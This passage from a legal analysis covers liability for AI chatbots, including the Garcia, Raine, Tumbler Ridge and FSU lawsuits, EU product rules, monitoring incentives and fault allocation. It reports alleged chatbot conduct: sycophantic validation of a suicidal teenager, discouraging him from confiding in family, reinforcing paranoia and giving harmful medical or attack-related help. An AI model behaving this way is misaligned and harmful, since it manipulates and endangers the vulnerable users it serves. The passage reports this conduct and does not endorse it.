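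Industry custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. If every large chatbot company shows a helpline number, a company that does not will struggle to explain why, but one that does can still lose if the jury thinks the whole industry does too little. That risk gives firms a reason to exceed the industry norm. They did not have this reason in *Walters*, where OpenAI benefited from evidence that it led its competitors.

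A competitor's practice can help either side in a lawsuit. In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, but directed them not to when a user might be at imminent risk of self-harm. A claimant could cite the feature as proof that it is easy to build, while a defendant could point to the exception as evidence that a safety-minded competitor thought ending the conversation was the wrong response to a crisis.

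The California Supreme Court held in *Kim* that in strict liability cases, evidence of industry custom may help a jury judge whether a design strikes the right balance between safety, cost and usefulness. A maker may not use it just to show that it behaved as well as its competitors. California also lets claimants in such cases present a maker's later safety improvements, so the safeguards that OpenAI has added since these deaths could become evidence that they were feasible earlier.

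### What *Garcia* decided

The best-known American ruling on harmful conversations is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional and custom characters. He died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway denied most of the defendants' motions to dismiss.

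Mealey's reported the next day (*Judge*, 2025) that Conway had found that an AI chatbot is a product under Florida law and that its output is not protected speech. Both statements overstate her order.

Conway held that Character.AI was a product only "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", which excluded claims that arise from the ideas or expressions in it. She relied on older cases in which courts had refused to treat the content of books, games and films as products. She also relied on a Florida case about a Lyft driver, in which a trial court had treated the ride-hailing app as a product because the claim concerned its distracting design rather than any ideas or expression in it.

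Garcia objected to the content of the conversations, namely sexual exchanges and remarks about suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway treated these as design choices and reasoned that they had made the harmful conversations possible. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) describes the result more cautiously than Mealey's did, stating that the app "may be considered" a product.

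This line is easy to apply to an age check but much harder to apply to a crisis safeguard. Conway counted the characters' human mannerisms, such as writing "uhm", as design, even though they exist only in the characters' words. A safeguard that stops a conversation about suicide is also a feature of the app, but it works by judging content. The distinction encourages claimants to describe their complaint as a missing feature. It also gives firms a reason to add features that a judge can easily see, such as age checks and reporting buttons, even if changing how the model responds to users in despair would save more lives.

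Conway left open whether the chatbot's output is speech, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The company had mostly compared its chatbot with video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining what made the output expressive in the same way. Conway also ruled partly in the company's favour, holding that it may assert its users' right to receive speech, so it can raise that argument on their behalf if the output is later found to be speech.

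Three further rulings affect how firms might respond:

- Conway found that the company could owe a duty of care even though it had no custody of Sewell. By releasing the app, it had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control.
- She let the failure-to-warn claim continue. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers, and she did not have to show a history of obeying warnings.
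- She let Garcia pursue Google, both as the maker of a component and for allegedly helping Character Technologies. Part of the reason was that Google's own researchers had written about the dangers of such models. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that at this stage Conway could not consider any evidence of what Google had done to correct them.

She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

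In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. No court decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. The order does not bind other judges.

### The free-speech defence

Character Technologies had argued that every claim had to fail, whatever its legal label. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company relied on a long line of cases in which courts threw out negligence and product claims over allegedly harmful songs, films and games, including cases about suicide. The company argued that if a rock band is not liable for a listener's death, a company whose program writes fiction with its users should not be either, and that damages would push companies to withhold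 lawful conversations from millions of other people.

The reply is that a person had chosen the words in those older cases. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, Conway relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a content decision to a language model. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argues that the developers do, because they code, train and fine-tune the model to produce the kind of output they want. FIRE also calls Conway's treatment of the question cursory.

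FIRE's argument has a drawback for the companies, because the more a developer insists that the output carries the developer's own message, the harder it becomes to claim that a particular reply was an unforeseeable accident. Relying on the users' right to receive speech avoids this difficulty and is probably the stronger basis for the defence.

A ruling that chatbot output is speech would mostly protect firms from claims over what a chatbot wrote, including claims that it should have refused to discuss a subject. Claims over missing age checks or parental controls would be more likely to survive. The dispute continues in a Florida lawsuit over a mass shooting, in which a widow has argued that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

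### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself on 11 April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), calls the case the first wrongful-death lawsuit against the company. They allege that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him specific instructions.

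Much of their case concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. The Raines argue that OpenAI built GPT-4o to keep people talking, and that a model which affirms everything is dangerous for someone in despair. They also allege that OpenAI compressed the model's safety testing into about a week to launch before a competing Google product. In an amended complaint, they added that OpenAI had loosened its rules. They allege that its earlier guidelines required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm, while those of May 2024 required it not to change or quit the conversation.

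If the Raines prove this last allegation, it would help them show that an alternative design was feasible, because the alternative would be OpenAI's own earlier design. OpenAI could answer that it changed the rule to help people in distress, who may have nobody to talk to if the chatbot flatly refuses. A jury would then have to decide which approach was safer, and would need evidence from psychologists as well as engineers.

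OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. Its main arguments differ in strength.

OpenAI says that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, which supports an argument that he might have died anyway. This is not a complete defence, because a company can be liable for making an existing danger worse, and it is foreseeable that people with suicidal thoughts will use ChatGPT.

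OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. This is evidence of care, but it also suggests that the referrals were not working and that the system had repeatedly detected signs of danger without changing course. The Raines object to what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals, so the number of referrals does not answer their main complaint. Repeating a helpline message costs a firm little and is easy to count in court, but how well it protects the user depends on whether the rest of the conversation supports it.

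OpenAI can argue misuse because its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred users from getting around its safeguards. Makers are generally not liable for misuse they could not foresee. But it is easy to foresee that teenagers will ignore terms of use, so this argument probably does more to reduce OpenAI's share of the blame than to defeat the claim.

OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the strict liability claims fail.

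### The coordinated California cases

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* summarizes these and *Raine*, using the claimants' motion. Five of the eight concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, and two concern minors. In four, the families also argue that OpenAI violated a criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and that the violation itself proves negligence. They may find it hard to show that anyone at OpenAI acted deliberately, just as defamed public figures struggle to prove actual malice.

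Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court joined twelve cases into one proceeding, JCCP 5431, in his February 2026 *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*. One judge can now decide the questions the cases share, such as whether ChatGPT is a product and what OpenAI's internal documents show about testing. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve cases, including the Raines', until a trial judge was in place, which delayed challenges to the complaints as well as disputes over evidence.

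In their motion, the claimants challenge several features together: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, prompts to keep talking, and constant availability. Some of these features are also why people like ChatGPT. To win the argument over risks and benefits, the claimants will probably need to show that OpenAI could have limited a feature for people in distress without removing it for everyone. For example, a chatbot could still remember a user's favourite recipes but stop affirming his belief that his family hates him. In the case of Amaurie Lacey, who was 17, Tech Justice Law also alleges that OpenAI released GPT-4o without meaningful safety testing and relied on learning from what happened afterwards.

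*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more lawsuits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026 and expect them to join the proceeding. One concerns the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), he had no history of mental illness, and the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If so, OpenAI will find it harder than in *Raine* to blame earlier risk factors.

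Causation is still difficult in Mathias's case. His family says that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A conventional crisis filter would not flag a discussion of Greek ethics. The family would need to identify a feasible safeguard that detects when such a discussion becomes dangerous, or argue that OpenAI should have kept a 15-year-old out of the discussion.

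The other two claimants Tech Justice Law describes, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived what they call AI-induced psychosis. Unlike the families of users who died, they can testify firsthand about how the conversations affected them.

As of early December 2026, the coordinated court appears to have neither ruled on whether the product claims are legally sound nor set a trial date. Federal courts have issued one related ruling, in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg. Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoia. Her estate's case is part of the California proceeding. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause *Lyons* while the state cases continue (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

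Seeborg reasoned that deciding how ChatGPT contributed to her death would not necessarily decide how it contributed to his. He wrote that there was "doubt that resolution of the state court proceedings will resolve this matter", as quoted in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether OpenAI was careless. His decision means that two courts could reach different answers about the same model.

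### Does it matter whether ChatGPT is a product?

OpenAI made the same argument in Florida in October 2026, when it responded to three lawsuits over the mass shooting by contending that ChatGPT cannot be a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. ChatGPT also resembles a service because it writes a new answer for each user, as an adviser would.

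The argument for calling a chatbot a product is that the reasons for strict liability apply to ChatGPT about as well as to a car. One company designs a single system, sells it to hundreds of millions of people, knows far more about its dangers than they do, and can spread the cost of injuries through its prices. Users also don't get the individual professional judgment that normally distinguishes a service.

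If OpenAI wins this argument, the families can still sue for negligence, but in California the burden of proof would shift to them. Under the risk-benefit test for products, OpenAI would have to justify leaving out a safeguard. In a negligence claim, the families would have to show that leaving it out was unreasonable, and OpenAI could rely more on its testing records and on what its competitors do. A firm therefore has more reason to improve the design itself if its chatbot is a product, and more reason to document its process well if it is a service.

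### Medical advice

Plaintiffs in two 2026 lawsuits blame ChatGPT for medical harm. A Florida pastor sued in July, alleging that inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In October, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that controlled her seizures (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

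Causation may be easier to prove here than in the suicide cases, at least if the logs show that a patient followed a specific instruction. The product claim may be harder, because the harm comes from information, which Conway's distinction excludes. The parents' lawyers could instead describe the defect as a missing safeguard, such as a rule against ChatGPT writing a schedule for stopping seizure medication without a doctor's involvement. Such a rule is narrow and cheap to implement, but it could frustrate a patient who only wants to understand a schedule her doctor has already written.

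### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU has largely settled by legislation that software is a product. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces product liability rules from 1985, imposes strict liability and covers software whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is meant for, and any ability it has to learn after release. A company that markets a chatbot to lonely teenagers would have to meet safety expectations suited to them. A teenager's misuse of the chatbot is unlikely to be a complete defense if the company could have predicted it. The company also cannot exclude its liability in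 the terms of use.

The directive covers only certain kinds of harm:

| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Psychological harm that doctors recognise as a medical condition | Yes |
| Damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work | Yes |
| Loss of data not used for work | Yes |
| Purely financial loss, such as an exit fee or a full-price air ticket | No |
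| Harm to reputation, privacy violations or discrimination | No, on their own |

The phone company's customer and the repair shop would therefore recover nothing under these rules and would have to rely on other law. A family like the Raines might have a claim, as might someone in Mariah Hill's position who had a medical diagnosis.

Even so, a company could argue that the harm came from information, not software. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product. The EU's highest court took the same view of the older rules in 2021, when it ruled that an injured reader could not sue an Austrian newspaper's publisher over a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it meant minutes. A chatbot that gives the same advice differs from a newspaper because software generates the text, and a claimant can argue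 that the software lacked a check. European courts will have to decide how much that difference matters, much as Conway had to separate the app from the ideas in it.

The rules on evidence may change firms' incentives more than the definition of a product does. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. This could include test results and records of how a crisis filter performed. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

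Courts can also presume a defect, causation or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely. A company can rebut any of these presumptions, but it needs good records of how its safeguards performed. This gives companies a stronger reason than American law does to measure their safeguards before a lawsuit begins.

Under the old rules, a maker could often escape liability by showing that the defect arose after it released the product. That defence no longer covers defects caused by software updates, or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety, while the product remains under the maker's control. A chatbot company keeps control of its system after launch, so if it learns that long conversations weaken its safeguards, it cannot rely on the chatbot having seemed safe at launch. Makers can still argue that nobody could have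 discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available, but this now includes knowledge that becomes available while they keep control of the product, and countries may restrict the defence.

A deployer that sells a chatbot under its own name counts as its manufacturer, even if it rents the model. The developer can also be liable if the model is a defective component that the deployer built into the chatbot. An injured person can then claim full compensation from either company. This matters most when the deployer is a small company with few assets.

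The new rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to govern earlier ones. A chatbot launched before then may still come under the new rules after a substantial modification, and replacing its underlying model could well count as one. Each member state must write the directive into national law by the same date. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on existing national law until the legislature passes the new rules.

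## When monitoring creates knowledge and a duty to act

A safeguard that monitors for danger also records what it detects. That record shows that the firm took care if it responded well, but if it did nothing, the record helps an injured person prove that the firm could have foreseen the harm. Liability may therefore discourage firms from monitoring.

### How a flag becomes evidence

A flag usually reaches a jury in four steps:

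1. A classifier scores each message for signs of danger and flags those above a threshold.
2. The system stores the score with the message and the time.
3. Someone gets hurt and a lawsuit follows. The claimant's lawyers request the scores in discovery, and a court can penalise the firm for deleting them once it expected to be sued.
4. The lawyers present the scores in date order and argue that a reasonable company would have foreseen what happened next.

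Adam Raine's parents allege in their complaint that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025. The Raines published these figures before OpenAI had to hand over any documents, so discovery has yet to show what the live system recorded and whether anyone saw it.

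The Hand formula helps explain why such figures matter. Suppose a death causes a loss of $10 million and one user in ten million will die in a given week. The expected loss per user is $1, so paying $5 per user to have someone read their messages isn't worthwhile. If a flag raises a user's probability of death to one in a thousand, the expected loss is $10,000. Reading that user's messages is then worth the $5 even if it prevents only one in a hundred such deaths.

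The scores also help the Raines' product claims, because they make it harder for OpenAI to argue that it had no means of detecting the danger. But the Raines allege that the last photograph Adam sent, which showed preparations for his death, scored 0% for self-harm risk. OpenAI could cite this as proof that the scores were unreliable, while the Raines can argue that a competent system would have accounted for the months of messages before the photograph.

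If no employee read the scores, it is doubtful that OpenAI knew about the danger. The Raines can still win an ordinary negligence claim by showing that OpenAI should have known. But punitive damages in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud for which an officer, director or managing agent was responsible. Hundreds of unread scores are weaker evidence of this than one email in which an executive rejects a warning.

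### *Tarasoff* and the duty to protect strangers

Adam was OpenAI's own user. If a user attacks someone else, the victim first has to overcome the general rule that people have no duty to protect strangers from a third person's crimes. The best-known exception comes from a case about a therapist.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they released him because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior then ordered that no further action be taken. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

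In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court let Tatiana Tarasoff's parents pursue their claim against the therapists of the man who killed her. It held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, that could mean warning the victim or calling the police.

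Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result only because the psychologist had predicted violence. He objected to holding therapists liable for dangers they should have predicted but didn't. Under his rule, a therapist could avoid liability by not forming an opinion about whether a patient was dangerous. The majority's rule prevents this, but it relies on professional standards, and reading chatbot conversations is not an established profession.

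Courts and legislatures have since limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no duty to warn a neighbourhood about a released offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child. A California statute now limits therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims, and protects those who make reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. A Florida appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff* in 1991, partly because psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence.

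People confide in chatbots much as they do in therapists, and the company running the chatbot can read their messages and close their accounts. But the company does not diagnose its users, and it may have hundreds of millions of them. The comparison with therapists works better when there is one obvious target than when the target is a crowd. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a case with one target, in which ChatGPT allegedly helped a North Carolina woman plan her husband's murder.

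Claimants can avoid the comparison by arguing that the chatbot made the danger worse. Courts are much more willing to find a duty when a defendant helped create a risk than when it only failed to stop one. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) lists whether chatbot providers must identify likely misuse among the core unresolved issues.

### The Florida State University shooting

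On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. Phoenix Ikner, a student, has pleaded not guilty to murder, according to PBS. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the victims, sued OpenAI in May 2026.

In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Joshi alleges that Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months and that it identified his guns from photographs and explained how to use them. She argues that the conversations, taken together, "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that he was planning to hurt people, and that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognise the threat. She says OpenAI should have had such conversations flagged for human review, and that ChatGPT should have alerted a person that the police might need to investigate.

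One of her claims, according to News4JAX (2026), is for negligent entrustment, which normally covers giving something dangerous, such as a car, to someone the supplier knows or should know is likely to misuse it. Like her other negligence claims, it depends on what OpenAI could have learned about Ikner.

An OpenAI spokesperson denied wrongdoing (Fortune, 2026). In its motion to dismiss, the company argues that Ikner's plans were unforeseeable and that it had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The foreseeability argument is strongest for isolated questions about guns, which hunters and novelists also ask. It is weaker if the same user also asked when the student union was busiest, as Joshi alleges.

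Joshi alleges that Ikner was using ChatGPT in his car shortly before he opened fire. A human reviewer could hardly have read those messages and alerted the police in time, so her case for human review depends mostly on the earlier conversations.

A survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI in August (Cross 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. If Florida law applies, the victims can cite Judge Conway's view in *Garcia* that releasing a chatbot can create a foreseeable risk, though the person who died in that case was the chatbot's user. OpenAI can cite the state's rejection of *Tarasoff*.

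### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, so it cannot say that it noticed nothing.

The claimants allege that an automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). An internal safety team allegedly recommended telling the police, but OpenAI's leaders rejected this and only closed the account, after which Van Rootselaar opened another.

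The claimants say Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had the final say. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. The dispute could affect punitive damages, which depend on who at the company made the decision. After the shooting, OpenAI said it had considered a referral but had not seen the credible or imminent planning its policy then required. Sam Altman, its chief executive, publicly apologised for not alerting the police.

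Families and victims filed seven lawsuits in April. Thirty more claimants joined them in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province sued later that month, also alleging that OpenAI's leadership had overruled its staff, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

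OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the victims' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the shooting involves local policing, mental-health treatment and firearms regulation. A ruling on this request would not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police.

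Where the claims are heard could still affect the outcome. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to a motorist injured by a drunk guest. The court left more room for duties on people who create or control a risk and on businesses with responsibilities to the public. British Columbia also bars using an apology as proof of fault, so Altman's letter may be less useful to the claimants there.

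On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of Van Rootselaar's chat logs released (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). She set the release for 8 December and excluded conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT.

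Her order concerns public access and does not decide fault, but she described as "a central issue" how ChatGPT responded to someone who had "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". The claimants can therefore argue that OpenAI both contributed to the danger and failed to report it. The order also shows other firms that safety records and users' conversations may become public long before a trial.

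### Does liability reward not looking?

The two shootings allow a rough comparison. Joshi, in the Florida case, has to argue that OpenAI should have known, while the Tumbler Ridge claimants can argue that it did know, because its staff had looked.

This could discourage monitoring. Suppose four users of a chatbot commit attacks each year, and a court would award $10 million for each attack if the company lost. Monitoring would flag three of the four attackers and prevent one attack. Three attacks would still occur, two of them by flagged users.

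| | No monitoring | Monitoring, with flags treated as strong proof of fault | Monitoring, with credit for a reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of losing if the attacker was flagged | No flags | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of losing if the attacker was not flagged | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Expected liability | $4 million | $11 million | $3 million |

If courts treat a flag as strong proof of fault, monitoring prevents an attack but costs the company an extra $7 million. Costs with and without monitoring would be equal only if the company without monitoring lost 27.5% of its cases, rather than 10%. If courts instead ask whether the company responded reasonably, monitoring reduces its liability.

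In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, an online service that did not review users' posts, was like a bookshop, liable only for material it knew or had reason to know about. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it screened its message boards, and that ruling made it easier to sue Prodigy over a user's defamatory post. Congress responded with Section 230, partly to remove this disincentive to filtering. Section 230 probably does not cover a chatbot's own answers, so the disincentive could return.

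Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, has studied a similar difficulty in corporate crime, where a firm that investigates its employees may uncover evidence against itself. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) cite her argument that a firm's liability should depend on how much it invests in monitoring and policing itself. They also propose using an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of whether the people behind it met the standard of care, so the lack of a monitor would count against the firm.

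Negligence law can already hold firms liable for failing to learn of a danger. The owners in *The T.J. Hooper* were liable because their tugs had no working radios, which left them unaware of the storm. According to Mealey's *Widow Alleges ChatGPT Encouraged Florida State Shooting* (2026), Joshi's lawyers similarly argue that OpenAI either ignored the warning signs or never took the measures needed to recognise them. Where the law requires actual knowledge, courts can often treat deliberate efforts to avoid learning a fact as knowledge of it.

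Avoiding monitoring also doesn't remove the most damaging evidence, which is the conversations themselves. Adam Raine's parents found his on his phone, and a jury can read them without any monitoring scores. A company with no monitoring would then have to explain why it never checked them.

These replies show that having no monitoring at all is risky for a large company, especially when its competitors monitor. They are less convincing when a company monitors but limits what it learns. It can set the threshold so high that few messages are flagged, delete scores after a few days, or let the filter trigger a helpline message without alerting an employee. Each choice has a respectable explanation, such as privacy or cost, so a court would struggle to tell whether the company was being prudent or avoiding knowledge. If liability leads companies to avoid knowledge, they probably do so mainly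 through choices like these.

### The costs of acting on a flag

False alarms are an even bigger problem here than with self-harm, because far fewer users are planning an attack. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, and a filter detects 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The filter would raise about 100,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at $5 each would cost about $500,000, which a large company can afford.

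Mistaken referrals to the police are a harder problem than the review itself. If reviewers refer 80% of the real attackers they see and only 1% of the false alarms, the police receive 72 useful reports and about 1,000 mistaken ones, so roughly fourteen in fifteen referrals concern people who planned no attack. Some of these people would get an unexpected police visit because they wrote a violent story, and such a visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental-health crisis. The mistaken reports also leave the police less time for real threats.

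A referral to police does not guarantee prevention. The police knew about Poddar and let him go. Canadian police said after the Tumbler Ridge shooting that they had previously visited Van Rootselaar's home over mental-health concerns and had once seized guns there. OpenAI can argue that a report would have changed nothing. The claimants can answer that it might have given police the information they lacked, since it would have concerned planning for an attack.

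Privacy law is less of an obstacle in an emergency. The Stored Communications Act, where it applies, lets a provider disclose messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Routine screening is more contentious. British Columbia is suing OpenAI for not telling the police about a user's conversations, while the province's independent privacy office is investigating how the company uses personal information. OpenAI has gone to court to challenge the office's demand for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

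People may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them. The dissenting judges in *Tarasoff* feared this would happen with therapists, and some evidence supports them. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared US states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims increased homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients hid violent thoughts or therapists avoided dangerous patients. An effect of that size is hard to separate from other differences between states, and the finding may not apply to chatbots. Still, a user who fears the police can switch to a model that runs on their own computer, which no company monitors.

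### New referral policies and Rule 407

In August 2025, two months after it banned Van Rootselaar's account, OpenAI said it sends conversations about harming others to a small team of human reviewers, who may contact the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, method and time with ChatGPT. It wrote that it would report the banned account if the account were discovered today, and promised Canadian police a direct contact. In May 2026 it introduced Trusted Contact, which lets adults name someone OpenAI may notify if automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. This avoids involving the police,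 but it only helps users who sign up beforehand and does not address threats to others.

A company may hesitate to make such changes if a jury could treat them as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence reduces that risk by barring claimants from using later improvements to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defective product or design, or the need for a warning. It covers any measure that would have made the earlier injury less likely. The rule exists mainly to avoid discouraging repairs.

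The rule lets a judge admit the evidence for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or proving ownership, control or feasibility if the company disputes these. If OpenAI argued in the Tumbler Ridge cases that it had no workable way to refer more users to the police, the claimants could cite its new criteria in response. The rule would normally exclude the new criteria if OpenAI argued only that the old ones were reasonable.

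The rule covers only measures taken after the injury in question. Joshi generally cannot use the August 2025 referral policy to prove carelessness, because it came after the Florida shooting. The policy was already in place before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so those claimants can ask whether OpenAI followed it. The looser criteria of 2026 could become evidence in a lawsuit over a later attack.

Rule 407 also protects repairs better than it protects the investigations that lead to them. Several federal appeals courts have held that a company's analysis of an accident is not a remedial measure, so claimants may use the analysis even when they cannot mention the repair. A court could treat OpenAI's statement that it would now report the account as either one, because the statement describes a new policy and reassesses an old decision. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to lower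 its referral threshold without recording how many past attackers the old one had missed, even though the engineers would need that number to choose a better threshold.

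## How fault rules, contracts and insurance move the loss

When a chatbot injures someone, a jury may find several parties careless, including the injured person. State law then determines how much of the loss each party bears. The firms can shift their shares between themselves by contract, and an insurer may end up paying some or all of the loss. Each shift changes who has a financial reason to install a safeguard.

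### Dividing $100,000

Suppose a start-up runs an online pharmacy with a chatbot built on a rented model. The chatbot tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together. The leaflet in the box warns against combining them, but he doesn't read it and is hospitalized. His treatment and lost wages come to $100,000. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the start-up, which never checked the chatbot's answers against a list of drug interactions. It assigns 30% to the model's developer, which knew that the model made such mistakes and did not tell its business customers, and 10% to the customer.

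A customer's own fault can reduce or bar his claim. Under comparative fault, the court deducts his share of the fault, so a customer who is 10% at fault for a $100,000 loss can claim $90,000. Under contributory negligence, which only four states and Washington, D.C. still apply to most negligence cases, any fault bars the claim. Most states use comparative fault with a cut-off. If the cut-off is 50%, a customer who is 49% at fault for the same loss can claim $51,000, and one who is 50% at fault gets nothing.

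States also differ in how much the customer can collect from each firm. Under several liability, each firm pays only its share. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the full $90,000 from either firm, which can then ask the other for its share. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a firm with most of the fault. Others divide a bankrupt firm's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault.

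| Rule | Start-up pays | Developer pays | Customer receives | Developer pays if the start-up is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault, several liability | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative fault, joint and several liability | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
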